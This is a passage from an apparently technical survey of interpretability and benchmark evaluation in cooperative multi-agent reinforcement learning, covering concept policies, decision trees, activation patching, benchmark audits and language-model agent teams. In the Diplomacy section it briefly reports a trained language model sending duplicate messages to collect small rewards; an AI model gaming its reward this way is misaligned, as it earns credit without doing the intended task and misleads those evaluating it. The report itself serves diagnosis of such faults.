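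In the intervention test, a large drop shows that a cook uses information about its teammate, but the cook might use it only to avoid collisions. A small drop is also ambiguous when concepts are replaced one at a time, because the network may be able to get the same information from another concept. The concepts' names can mislead too, because each estimate is a number such as 0.93, and its exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept, which is called leakage.

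Grupen and colleagues report that concept policies performed as well as ordinary ones. But concept policies take more preparation, because someone has to list the concepts in advance and obtain correct values for them. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a domain expert supplies the concepts and can improve performance by correcting wrong estimates while the robots are running. Because an expert's list may leave out something the robots need, some designs let other information bypass the concepts. The more information bypasses them, the less the actions may depend on the concepts.

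### Readable value functions and decision trees

Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put concepts in a different place. Their method, CMQ, builds them into the mixing network that combines the agents' Q-values:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_k \alpha_k\big[\,p_k Q_k^{+} + (1-p_k)\,Q_k^{-}\big] + f(s)$$

Here $p_k$ is the estimated probability that concept $k$ is active in the current state. $Q_k^{+}$ and $Q_k^{-}$ are weighted combinations of the agents' Q-values, one for when the concept is active and one for when it is not. The weight $\alpha_k$ sets how much the concept counts, and $f(s)$ depends only on the state.

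With 16 concepts, CMQ did better than QMIX and QPLEX on most of the StarCraft maps. On the hardest maps, it raised the average win rate by nearly 20% over earlier methods, although it did not lead on every map. Readability therefore does not seem to reduce performance here.

It is less clear how much a person can learn from the concepts. The published training objective contains only the usual error in the team's value, with no term for concept labels, so somebody has to study when a concept is active and guess what it means. Ge and colleagues illustrate this with one randomly chosen concept in one battle. A unit's contribution was high early on, probably while it was under attack, and became strongly negative once it died. They also explain how an expert could override a concept, but report no results from doing so.

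Overriding a concept after training would not change the agents' behaviour, because the agents no longer use the mixing network. CMQ's concepts, like QCoFr's coefficients for groups of agents, can at most show how training combined the agents' values, and they don't make each agent's own network easier to interpret.

Decision trees address that part of the problem. In a *soft decision tree*, each branching point computes a weighted sum of the inputs $x$ and turns it into a probability of going left:

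$$p_{\text{left}}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

MIXRTs, a 2025 method from a group that includes Zhu and Chen, represents each agent's values with soft decision trees with memory and combines those values into a team value. A tree's output is an average over its end points, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. A reader can follow the most probable path and see which inputs had large weights along it.

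The trade-off between readability and performance depends largely on the size of the tree. A tree with four levels of branching has up to 15 branching points, which may be too few for a hard task, while one with ten levels has up to 1,023, which is too many to read in practice. Giving the policy memory makes the tree harder to read, because some of its inputs are then unnamed numbers that summarise the past.

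### Examining a trained network

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue for explaining trained networks without changing them. In their view, models designed to be interpretable are often too rigid for complex tasks, lose performance and miss behaviour that emerges between agents. Methods that convert a trained network into a decision tree also struggle with complex models. Analysing the trained networks directly avoids these problems and works on existing teams.

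Concept policies and CMQ did not show the performance loss that Poupart and colleagues expect, but they were tested on small teams. The practical argument is stronger, because a company whose warehouse agents already work well together is unlikely to retrain them from scratch to make their policies readable.

Three of the techniques they discuss are easiest to explain with robot 2 at its aisle.

**Relevance backpropagation** divides an output among the inputs that produced it. If the Q-value for waiting is 8 and two neurons contributed to it in the ratio 3 to 1, they receive relevance of 6 and 2. The method keeps dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in the same way until every cell in the robot's 3 × 3 view has a share.

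**Activation patching** is an experiment in which researchers run the network twice, once with robot 3 in view and once without, and copy the activity of some neurons from the first run into the second. If robot 2 now stops in front of an empty aisle, those neurons carry information that makes it stop.

**Sparse autoencoders** rewrite a network's activity $x$ as a much longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero:

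$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b), \qquad \text{minimising}\;\; \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

Here $\hat x$ is the activity reconstructed from $z$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers hope that each entry of $z$, called a *feature*, has one meaning that a person can recognise.

Poupart and colleagues suggest many uses for such techniques in teams, such as looking for roles in the weights of a QMIX mixing network, estimating each agent's contribution with relevance backpropagation, or adjusting the activity inside agents so that a swarm spreads out over several goals. They call these directions speculative and report no experiments. The existing work on teams that they cite mostly uses Shapley values, diversity measures, extracted decision trees and predicted concepts. Singh and Rosman's method does pass a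 critic's output back to the agents, but it was designed to improve training.

Parameter sharing could make activation patching easier in teams than in other settings. Robots 2 and 3 run on the same network, so a researcher could copy activations from one robot to the other and see whether the second then behaves like the first.

### What people could do with explanations of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory, negotiate with one another and sometimes betray their allies, so it is only partly cooperative. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model to play Diplomacy and studied how its behaviour changed. They had 6,400 recorded games from two training runs, and the model improved in only one of them.

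The study applied sparse autoencoders to a separate language model, Gemma 3, rather than to the model trained in the study. Gemma processed the transcripts, and the autoencoder converted Gemma's activations into about 262,000 possible features of the text, such as references to Napoleon. The study therefore analysed recorded behaviour, using a tool designed for looking inside networks.

Yan and colleagues picked out features that became more or less common during training. A language model then grouped related features into hypotheses, for example that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona. As an alternative, they had language models summarise the games and propose hypotheses from the summaries.

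The hypotheses were tested in three ways. Three developers of the training environment rated whether each one was helpful. Language-model judges decided which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Thirty-two volunteers did the same task.

| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful by experts | Significantly helped model judges | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
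|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 90% | 21% | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 90% | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 45% | not tested |

The experts liked the summaries best, but most of the hypotheses from them made the volunteers less accurate. Without a hypothesis, volunteers were right 48% of the time, which is about chance. Accuracy rose to 100% with the hypothesis that players increasingly divide the map into spheres of influence, and fell to 20% with the one about diplomacy in foreign languages. A hypothesis can be true of thousands of games and still mislead someone comparing only two short excerpts, and several excerpt pairs for the diplomacy hypothesis contained no foreign language.

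The individual percentages are rough, because the volunteers gave only 277 answers across 18 hypotheses. The published gains all use the same 48% baseline, so they do not account for differences in difficulty between excerpt pairs. The broad result, that people are poor judges of whether an explanation helps them, is more secure.

In another test, Yan and colleagues added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They describe ten games per condition and report a *t* statistic of 2.91, which would be clearly significant. However, their published averages and spreads give that value only with 20 games per condition. With ten, they give about 2.06, which is borderline.

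The features helped find specific faults. The unsuccessful run never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. A feature for that command differed between the two runs starting at the sixth batch of training, three batches before their rewards diverged. Two other related features showed that the successful model sent duplicate messages, each of which earned a small reward, and wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both behaviors. Two runs are too few to show how often such signals would be false alarms.

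### Attention in a population of 1,000

Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, did look at the inner workings of a large population of agents. Their 1,000 agents do not form a team in the sense of a Dec-POMDP, because each has its own reward. In every episode, a hidden value is either 0 or 1. Some agents receive a noisy hint about it, and at each step every agent guesses 0 or 1 or abstains, after observing its neighbours' previous guesses. Its reward is

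$$r_i = \alpha T_i + (1-\alpha)\,C_i$$

where $T_i$ rewards a correct guess and $C_i$ rewards agreement with neighbours. When Seier and colleagues trained conforming agents without further precautions, they all made the same guess from the first step, before any discussion. Seier and colleagues prevented this with other-play, randomly swapping the labels 0 and 1 for each agent.

Each agent's network has an attention layer, which assigns a weight to every neighbour's guess. The weights add up to 1, so an agent that treats five sources equally gives each a weight of 0.2. To compare agents with different numbers of neighbours, the researchers multiplied each weight by the number of sources. Equal treatment then always gives a score of 1, while a weight of 0.4 among five sources gives a score of 2. An agent's *perceived importance* is the average score it receives from the agents that observe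 it, including itself.

They compared these scores with a network of 1,000 users from the machine-learning community on Bluesky, a social media site, where likes showed who paid attention to whom. The scores matched best at α = 0.2, when agreement made up 80% of the reward's weighting. The model had received only the network's structure, not the likes. But simpler rules of thumb matched the data about as well, and the model missed a group of users with few followers but high importance. It also did poorly on a network of members of the US Congress, perhaps because politicians have incentives that the model leaves out.

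This comparison tests whether the population resembles people, not whether the attention weights explain the agents' guesses. Later layers can ignore a heavily weighted input or amplify a lightly weighted one. A more direct test would be to remove one neighbour's guess and check whether the agent's own guess changes. The weights also vary with what the neighbours guess, so there is no single correct set. Seier and colleagues averaged them over simulated episodes and found that other reasonable choices made little difference.

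In a second measurement, the researchers froze the trained neural network and added one layer that learned to estimate the hidden value from the agent's internal state. In conforming populations, many agents guessed the opposite of this estimate. This happened more often in the two social media networks than in a network of 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers. In one episode on the Congress network, most agents in one cluster guessed wrongly even though the estimates from their internal states were correct. Judged by their guesses alone, these agents would have seemed to lack the information. The estimates show that their internal states contained it, but not that their policies used it.

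### Explanations in words

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) generate charts and sentences for people who may have no use for attention weights, such as an operator on a warehouse floor. They observe a trained team, describe each situation with yes-or-no features chosen by the user, and count how often one situation leads to another. In a rescue task with three robots, this produced a model with 63 states and 577 transitions. The resulting chart shows the most probable route through the model in three steps: two robots rescue the victim, two remove an obstacle, and one puts out a fire.

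The method also answers questions such as "When do these agents do this task?" It collects the situations in which the agents do the task and those in which they don't, then finds the shortest logical formula that separates the two. A template turns the formula into a sentence. The computation grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method keeps only those relevant to the question. It handled tasks with up to 19 agents.

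That version assumes a policy that observes the whole team. When each robot acts on its own observations, their records may not show who finished first. Suppose robot 1 fetches shelf A, robot 2 fetches shelf B, and then both lift a heavy shelf C. Both fetches come before the lift, but it is unknown which fetch came first. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) draw such cases as a diagram with separate branches for A and B that meet at C. Their written explanations use "must" for a condition that the diagrams establish and "may" for one whose order is uncertain.

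In user studies of both versions, people with the explanations answered significantly more questions correctly and gave higher ratings for understanding and satisfaction. The correct answers make this better evidence than ratings alone. But the explanations come from what the robots did, not from how their networks work, so the word "must" can be too strong. If the robots always fetch shelf A before shelf C because A is nearer, the method may report that they must fetch A first. They might still fetch C if someone removed A, but only an experiment would show this.

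### From each agent to the team

The policies and the environment together determine how the team behaves, apart from chance. But an explanation that a person can use leaves out most of this information, possibly including how the agents interact. Suppose every robot follows the rule "if another robot is at the aisle entrance, wait". This rule fully explains what each robot does. Yet when two robots arrive at opposite ends of the entrance, both wait forever. A reader can work this out for two robots, but with a hundred, running the simulation may be the only practical way to find the jams. Grupen and colleagues call interpreting many agents over time "combinatorially more complex" than understanding single decisions.

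Looking at agents in pairs can also give the wrong answer. In the game Clean Up, agents earn individual rewards for eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a river. Interventions on the concepts of agents 1 and 2 affected both agents' rewards in similar ways, so the two appeared to be coordinating. The researchers then fitted a sparse statistical model to the outcomes of all the interventions, linking those with similar effects. The model linked agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution with its estimate of which way agent 4 was facing, but it did not link agent 1's concepts about agent 2 with agent 2's concepts about agent 1. Agent 1 was waiting for agent 4 to leave and clean the river, then eating the apples that grew where agent 4 had been. Disturbing either estimate sent agent 1 into agent 2's path.

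The links only show that interventions had similar outcomes, so the researchers still had to watch the agents to work out what they were doing. In this case, even a careful study of agents 1 and 2 alone would have produced a wrong explanation.

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the joint behaviour. Its method records a team's actions over many episodes, keeps the actions that at least two agents take in the same interval, and merges repeats. For a StarCraft battle with four tanks, it produced a short plan: retreat, spread out, advance, then attack the enemies one at a time in a fixed order.

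In a test of the plan, the tanks carried it out without the trained policy and won 93.2% of battles, compared with 93.7% for the original QMIX team. Removing the steps in which the tanks spread out cut their win rate to 19.8%.

This test is demanding as a check that the plan works, but it gives weaker evidence that the plan explains the network. The battle has little randomness, so a fixed sequence of moves can win without reacting to anything. The QMIX policy may also follow a fixed sequence, or it may respond to the enemy in ways that these battles rarely require. Comparing the plan with the policy when the enemies start in new positions would help distinguish these possibilities. Wai and colleagues also applied the method to two tasks with randomly placed objects, but the published win rates for executed plans do not cover those tasks.

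Thirty-one people rated the explanations around 3.9 out of 5. One question was whether the explanation contained accurate information, but viewers of a video can judge that only by whether it fits what they saw.

Poupart and colleagues point out that trained networks come without a correct explanation to compare against. Researchers can get around this by testing a method on a team whose workings they already know. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* does this on a small scale for the statistical model used in Clean Up. Two agents each choose a lever, and agent 1 then chooses a door only if both levers are correct. The model correctly linked agent 1's choice of door to agent 2's choice of lever, but the payoffs came from a calculation, not from trained agents. In a harder test, researchers would train robots to imitate a hand-written rule, such as giving way only to robot 3, and ask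 someone who had not seen the rule to recover it from the networks.

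## Audits of what the benchmarks and published comparisons test

It helps to know whether a task requires coordination, and whether a team would score as well in another laboratory, before explaining how the team coordinates. Researchers have studied these questions by reading large numbers of published papers and by training agents without the information that a task supposedly requires.

### How papers report their comparisons

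Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) recorded how methods were evaluated in 75 papers on cooperative teams, published from 2016 to April 2022, in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. Half the papers reported a win rate, 31.3% a return and 14.6% a reward. In 19 of the 29 environments, papers used only one type of measure. None of these measures distinguishes teams that earn the same return in different ways, as some of Cardei and colleagues' teams did.

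Twenty-six of the 75 papers reported no measure of spread, so their readers can't tell a reliable improvement from a lucky seed. In papers that used SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, each method was most often trained five times. A method that fails completely in one training run out of ten has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five and looking perfectly reliable.

QMIX was the most popular algorithm in the sample, with 35 papers, and its published scores on the same StarCraft map often differed widely. On one map, differences in game version and training length explained part of the variation, but scores still differed between papers that matched on these and every other reported detail. A new method that beats QMIX may therefore have beaten only a weak version of it.

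The choice of maps can also change how methods rank. SMAC has 23 maps, and most papers used only some of them. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC experiments, which covered 14 maps with five runs each. Across all 14, QMIX was better than VDN. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster. The reanalysis does not show that anyone selected maps to change a ranking.

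By 2021, the best published win rates were close to 100% on most of the popular SMAC maps, which left little room to measure further progress. Papadopoulos and colleagues later found that many methods with leading results on SMAC and Google's football simulator may do worse than standard methods on tasks without an opposing team. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) argues that inconsistent baselines and evaluation make it hard to tell whether methods for training teams only from recorded data have improved.

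### A standard protocol and its uptake

Gorsane and colleagues propose a default protocol:

- Train each algorithm ten times per task, for 2 million steps if it can reuse old experience and 20 million if it can't.
- Test the team for 32 episodes every 10,000 steps, and report the return as well as any measure specific to the environment, such as the win rate.
- Take the best joint policy found during training and test it on 320 more episodes.
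- Rescale the returns on each task to lie between 0 and 1, then combine the tasks using the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.
- Give 95% confidence intervals for all of these results, and publish the settings, code and raw data.

They also want each environment's designers to fix its set of tasks, so that authors can't choose their own, and they recommend testing on more than one environment.

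Testing the best policy on new episodes corrects the upward bias of the maximum return. Other parts of the protocol need more care. The rescaled return is

$$\frac{G-G_{\min}}{G_{\max}-G_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are taken over all the algorithms in the comparison. If two algorithms earn 90 and 100, they score 0 and 1. If someone adds a third algorithm that earns nothing, the first two score 0.9 and 1, although neither has changed.

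The interquartile mean is also a poor guide to how often training fails. It leaves out the lowest quarter of the scores, so a method that fails in one run out of ten can look as good as one that never fails. The protocol's performance profiles partly make up for this by showing what share of runs exceeds each score.

Ten runs may also be too few for the recommended confidence intervals. The protocol uses the bootstrap, which estimates how much the result might vary by resampling the existing runs. If none of the ten runs failed, no resample can contain a failure. *Position* (2024), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, reports that such intervals often missed the true value when there were few runs. It recommends at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment, which few laboratories could afford for StarCraft.

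Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share of papers that stated how many evaluation episodes they used had fallen from 75% in 2021 to 63%. QMIX's scores still varied widely, except on easy maps. About a third of papers still lacked a measure of spread, if that is what Singh and colleagues' figures of 33.8% for the older papers and 31% for the new ones mean. (Their text describes these as the papers that did report one, but the first figure is close to the 26 out of 75 that did not.)

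This follow-up came too early to measure the influence of the protocol, which appeared in September 2022. Practice has remained mixed. Some later studies trained each method ten times, but Cardei and colleagues used five seeds in 2026.

### StarCraft battles won without looking

A comparison can follow a fair protocol and still use a task that tests coordination poorly. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents on SMAC, letting them observe only the current time step and their own identity number. With no information about enemies or teammates, each agent could only learn a sequence of actions and repeat it in every battle, which is called an *open-loop* policy.

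If a battle always starts the same way and contains no randomness, an open-loop policy can be as good as any other. On several SMAC maps, open-loop agents trained with MAPPO won as often as agents with full observations. On others, such as one with 27 marines against 30, they did clearly worse but still won often. Ellis and colleagues also trained open-loop agents with QMIX on the maps that the MAPPO agents had not completely solved. At least one of the two methods produced a good open-loop policy on all but four maps.

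A high win rate on these maps is therefore no evidence that ordinary agents use what they see, although they may still use it.

Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict a trained QMIX team's Q-values from the time step alone. The error was 5 to 10% of the average value for most of an episode. This is weaker evidence than the open-loop victories, because the choice between two actions can depend on a difference of one or two percent in Q-value. The time step may predict Q-values well because a team's prospects probably follow a similar course in most battles.

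The new benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the units on each team and their starting positions, and gives units more realistic sight and attack ranges. Open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any of its maps. QMIX and MAPPO won far less often than on the old maps, especially when outnumbered. When the two sides were equal in number, the task was not noticeably harder for teams of 20 than for teams of five.

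Randomness forces agents to use their observations, but each agent might still observe everything it needs. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability *meaningful* only if one agent observes something that is relevant to another agent's choice and the other agent can't observe or infer it. In the warehouse, this would happen if robot 1 had seen a blockage in an aisle that robot 2 was about to enter.

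To create this situation, Ellis and colleagues added a version in which only the first unit to spot an enemy is certain to see it, and each of the others can see it with probability $p$. With $p=1$, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the battles, but with $p=0$ they struggled to reach even modest win rates. Ellis and colleagues also had to remove a list that told each agent which attacks were possible, because hiding the enemies made little difference when agents had the list.

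The drop from $p=1$ to $p=0$ shows that the hidden information is valuable, but not how much of the loss better coordination could recover, because nobody knows how well the best possible team would do with $p=0$.

### Predicting teammates without observing them

Agents can also ignore their observations in a task about predicting their teammates' actions. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game for four agents. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts the others' actions, and the team's reward depends on how many predictions are right. Each agent observes its two neighbours' actions from the previous step.

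They also trained "blind" agents, which observed nothing at all, not even the time step. These did almost as well as the others:

| Agents | With training partners | After replacing two partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can succeed by settling on a convention. If each agent always picks the same action, the others can learn to predict it without looking. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two agents with ones that followed fixed rules, scores fell by about half, much as cross-play scores fall in Hanabi.

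A further experiment indicated that the networks were not the cause of the failure. Two learners trained from scratch with two partners that repeated a cycle of actions. The cycle started at a random point in each episode. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Tessera and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should require agents to use their observations and to use memory to reason about one another.

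### Five probes of a trained team

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined 37 scenarios from existing benchmarks. They trained teams with IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory, using ten seeds each and no parameter sharing. Agents with memory used a recurrent neural network (RNN), which carries information from one step to the next. Agents without memory used a feed-forward network (FF), which receives only the current observation.

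The **memory gap** is the difference between their returns:

$$\Delta = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}})$$

Tessera and colleagues compared runs with the same seed and used a statistical test to check that the gap was reliably above zero.

The other probes use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

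Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average entropy that remains after learning $X$. Mutual information is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. The conditional version, $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, measures how much information $X$ adds about $Y$ once $Z$ is known.

Suppose robot 2 is at an aisle and can't see whether robot 3 is inside. It waits if it saw robot 3 enter earlier, which happens half the time, and otherwise goes in. Someone who knows only robot 2's current view has one bit of uncertainty about what it will do. Also knowing its history removes all of that uncertainty, or 0.53 bits if robot 2 follows the rule only 90% of the time.

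In the formulas below, $o_i$ and $a_i$ are agent $i$'s current observation and action, and $h_i$ is its history before the current step.

- **History–action relevance**, $I(h_i; a_i \mid o_i)$, measures whether an agent's history helps predict its action beyond what its current observation reveals. For agents with memory, the history is the state of the recurrent network.
- **Private information flow**, $I(h_i,o_i; a_j \mid h_j,o_j)$, measures whether agent $i$'s information helps predict agent $j$'s action, given everything that agent $j$ knows.
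- **Action coupling**, $I(a_i; a_j \mid o_i,o_j)$, measures whether two agents' actions at the same step are related beyond what their current observations explain.
- **Directed action information** measures whether agent $i$'s past helps predict agent $j$'s next action beyond agent $j$'s own past, averaged over the $T$ steps of an episode:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(h_i^t; a_j^t \mid h_j^t)$$

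Tessera and colleagues divide each value by the remaining uncertainty about the action, so the results lie between 0 and 1. For robot 2, history–action relevance would be 1 in the first case and 0.53 in the second.

Estimates of mutual information from limited data can be above zero even when the variables are independent. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled the order of each agent's actions within every episode and recomputed the probes. Shuffling preserves how often each action occurs but removes any relation between the actions and the observations, time or the other agents. They counted an estimate only if it was higher than the average for the shuffled data.

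A scenario passes an information probe if any agent shows the property under any tested combination of algorithm and network. To count as benefiting from memory, a scenario needs both a significant memory gap and history–action relevance above the shuffled level.

### What the audit found

History–action relevance was above the shuffled level in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved the return in only 16 (43.2%). The table shows how many scenarios in each group passed. SMAX is a simplified simulator of StarCraft-like battles, and in MaBrax each agent controls part of a robot's body.

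| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
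| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Private information flow appeared in 70.3% of scenarios, action coupling in 64.9% and influence over time in 81.1%. MPE was the only benchmark in which every scenario passed all the tests. Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks rarely requires the kind of reasoning that makes Dec-POMDPs hard.

The overall percentages depend heavily on which benchmarks are in the sample. Memory helped in all 15 MPE and SMAX scenarios but in only one of the other 22. Five of those 22 are from Overcooked V1, where both cooks see the whole kitchen, so memory could add little.

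Memory also lets an agent count time steps, which is all that Ellis and colleagues' open-loop agents needed. A gain from memory therefore does not prove that agents inferred hidden information. Giving the memoryless agents the current time step as an input would show how much of the gain in SMAX comes from counting.

The opposite result is also ambiguous. In Overcooked V2, where the cooks can't see everything, agents with memory scored lower than memoryless agents in nine of the 11 layouts. The agents with memory may not have needed it, or may not have learned to use it. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that stronger or weaker algorithms could give different results on the same scenarios.

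Results on the three MPE tasks suggest that the probes do respond to how a task distributes information. In Speaker Listener, the listener can learn the goal only through a narrow message channel, and directed action information was highest. In Simple Reference, a wider channel carries the goal at every step, and history mattered least. In Simple Spread, agents must avoid one another's landmarks without messages, and the estimates of history–action relevance and private information flow were highest.

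### How far to trust the estimates

Tessera and colleagues check their probe on two versions of Overcooked. The designers of V2 deliberately hid information about teammates that V1 reveals, so a working probe should detect private information flow in more of the V2 layouts. It detected such flow in 20% of V1 layouts and 82% of V2 layouts.

There seems to be a difference between V1 and V2, but it is smaller than the gap between 20% and 82%. V1 teams trained only with IPPO, because a central critic adds nothing when every agent sees everything, so each V1 layout had two chances to pass and each V2 layout had four. V2 also includes six new layouts. On the five layouts that both versions share, using IPPO alone, the highest estimate rose from V1 to V2 in three and stayed the same in two.

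With this pass mark, the number of tries matters. An estimate that was pure noise around the shuffled average would exceed it, and so pass, half the time. The chance of at least one pass would be 75% with two independent tries and 94% with four. Tessera and colleagues call their rule conservative, which is true of findings that a property is absent but much less true of findings that one is present.

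Private information flow also has a more basic problem. When policies run separately, robot 2 chooses its action using only its own history, its current observation and a random draw that it doesn't share with anyone. Once robot 2's history and observation are known, robot 1's information can't improve a prediction of robot 2's action. The exact value of the probe is therefore zero for any such team, however well it coordinates. Robot 1 can influence robot 2 only through something that robot 2 observes, and the formula already conditions on what robot 2 observes.

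The positive estimates must then come from estimation error. History–action relevance should also be exactly zero for memoryless agents, because they have no access to their history. But in Overcooked V1, the estimates for these agents ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, and in four of the five layouts they were higher than the estimates for agents with memory.

Shuffling does not remove this error. In the real data, an agent's action depends on its observation. An estimator that captures only part of that observation can recover some of the rest from the agent's history or from a teammate's view of the same kitchen. In the shuffled data, the action no longer depends on the observation, so there is nothing to recover.

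The change from Overcooked V1 to V2 therefore shows that the estimates respond to what agents can see, but not that they measure a flow of private information. The memory gap is more reliable because it compares actual returns. Directed action information is also easier to defend in principle, because it leaves out agent $j$'s current observation and so can detect influence that reaches agent $j$ through what that agent has just seen.

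Even an exact measure of dependence would not establish a cause. Suppose a bell rings for a new order, and robot 1 hears it one step before robot 2. Both turn towards the goal. Robot 1's past then predicts robot 2's action, although robot 2 would have turned without robot 1. Tessera and colleagues make the general point and describe the probes as diagnostic tools rather than strict tests. Replacing what one agent observes about another, as Grupen and colleagues did with their cooks, gives better evidence of influence.

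The information probes can also miss coordination. If two robots always keep to the left, their actions never vary when they meet, so the mutual information between those actions is zero even though both robots follow the convention perfectly.

### What a benchmark has to withhold

Success on a benchmark is evidence of coordination only if agents can't succeed without it. The audits suggest four shortcuts to rule out:

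| Shortcut | What to withhold | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a memorised sequence | A predictable start | Train agents that see only the time step |
| Reacting to the current view | Some information that agents need later | Compare agents with memory to memoryless agents with a clock |
| Working everything out alone | Facts that only a teammate has seen | Compare with a team that shares all its observations |
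| Relying on habits from training | The familiar partners | Use cross-play, or replace some of the agents |

To test coordination, a benchmark that withholds information from some agents must also give their teammates a way to pass it on. If robot 1 knows about a blocked aisle but can neither send a message nor do anything that robot 2 can see, even the best team will fail. The task also has to reward teamwork, unlike Atif and colleagues' pursuit game, in which a single predator could catch the prey.

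These checks compare returns, so they avoid the problems of estimating mutual information. However, they require training extra teams, and a poor result for the restricted agents may only mean that they trained badly. A good result is more informative, because if blind agents can win a battle, winning it does not require sight.

A task that allows shortcuts can still be worth solving. A memorised routine may be enough for a company whose robots always start from the same places and never change partners. It becomes a problem when the company expects them to cope with a new floor plan or a replacement robot.

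### Few large teams

The audit contains little evidence about large teams. More than half of the 37 scenarios have two agents, and only three have ten or more. Those three are all SMAX battles, and the largest team has 20 agents. On the randomised SMAX maps, memory raised the return by 0.46 with five units, 0.40 with ten and 0.21 with 20. This could mean that memory matters less in larger teams or that larger teams are worse at learning to use it, but three maps are too few to tell.

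The same probes would also be difficult to apply to much larger teams. Like the diversity measures, they compare agents in pairs, so the computation grows quickly with team size. If a scenario passes whenever any agent shows a property, it is also more likely to pass by chance with a larger team.

An audit that compares agents only in pairs can also miss what a larger group does together. Suppose robots 1 and 2 each choose the left or right aisle at random, and robot 3 moves only if they chose different ones. Either choice alone gives no information about whether robot 3 moves, but the two together determine it. A pairwise audit would therefore find that robot 3 acts independently of the other two.

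## Language-model agents trained on a team reward

Most of the agents described so far could inform a teammate only through actions the teammate could see. Agents built on language models can write to each other in plain English, which should make it easier to find out how they coordinate.

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model serves as an agent, these tokens are its actions. Some form private reasoning, some call tools, for example to move to another room, and some form messages to teammates. The agent's observations are the tool results and messages it receives.

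Language models already share a vocabulary, whereas robots that learn to signal from scratch have to invent a code while their partners learn to read it. A designer can also explain the task to language models in a prompt. But credit assignment is harder for language models because a team may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward.

### Identical agents and one reward

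In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents trained on a team reward can learn to organise themselves. The agents in a team all run on the same small model and have no leaders, roles or turns. An agent can message one teammate or all of them, and it decides when to read the messages it receives. It can't see its teammates' reasoning or tool results.

In every episode, each agent gets a random name and a shuffled list of teammates, so the agents can't settle on a convention such as "agent 1 collects the results". The random relabelling in other-play works the same way.

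The whole team receives one reward:

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\sum_i |\tau_i|}{NL}\Big)\right)$$

Here $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens agent $i$ wrote, and $L$ is each agent's allowance, about 8,000 tokens. A successful team that uses half its allowance receives 0.875. A failed team receives 0 however little it wrote, so it gains nothing by giving up early. The reward uses the team's best answer instead of a sum over agents, because a sum would give larger teams more reward just for being larger.

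To decide what to reinforce, the training program lets eight separate teams attempt the same problem and compares their rewards. Team $g$ gets the advantage

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose two teams succeed and earn 0.9 each. Their advantage is 1.73, and that of the six failed teams is −0.58. Training then makes every token that the successful teams wrote more likely and every token that the failed teams wrote less likely.

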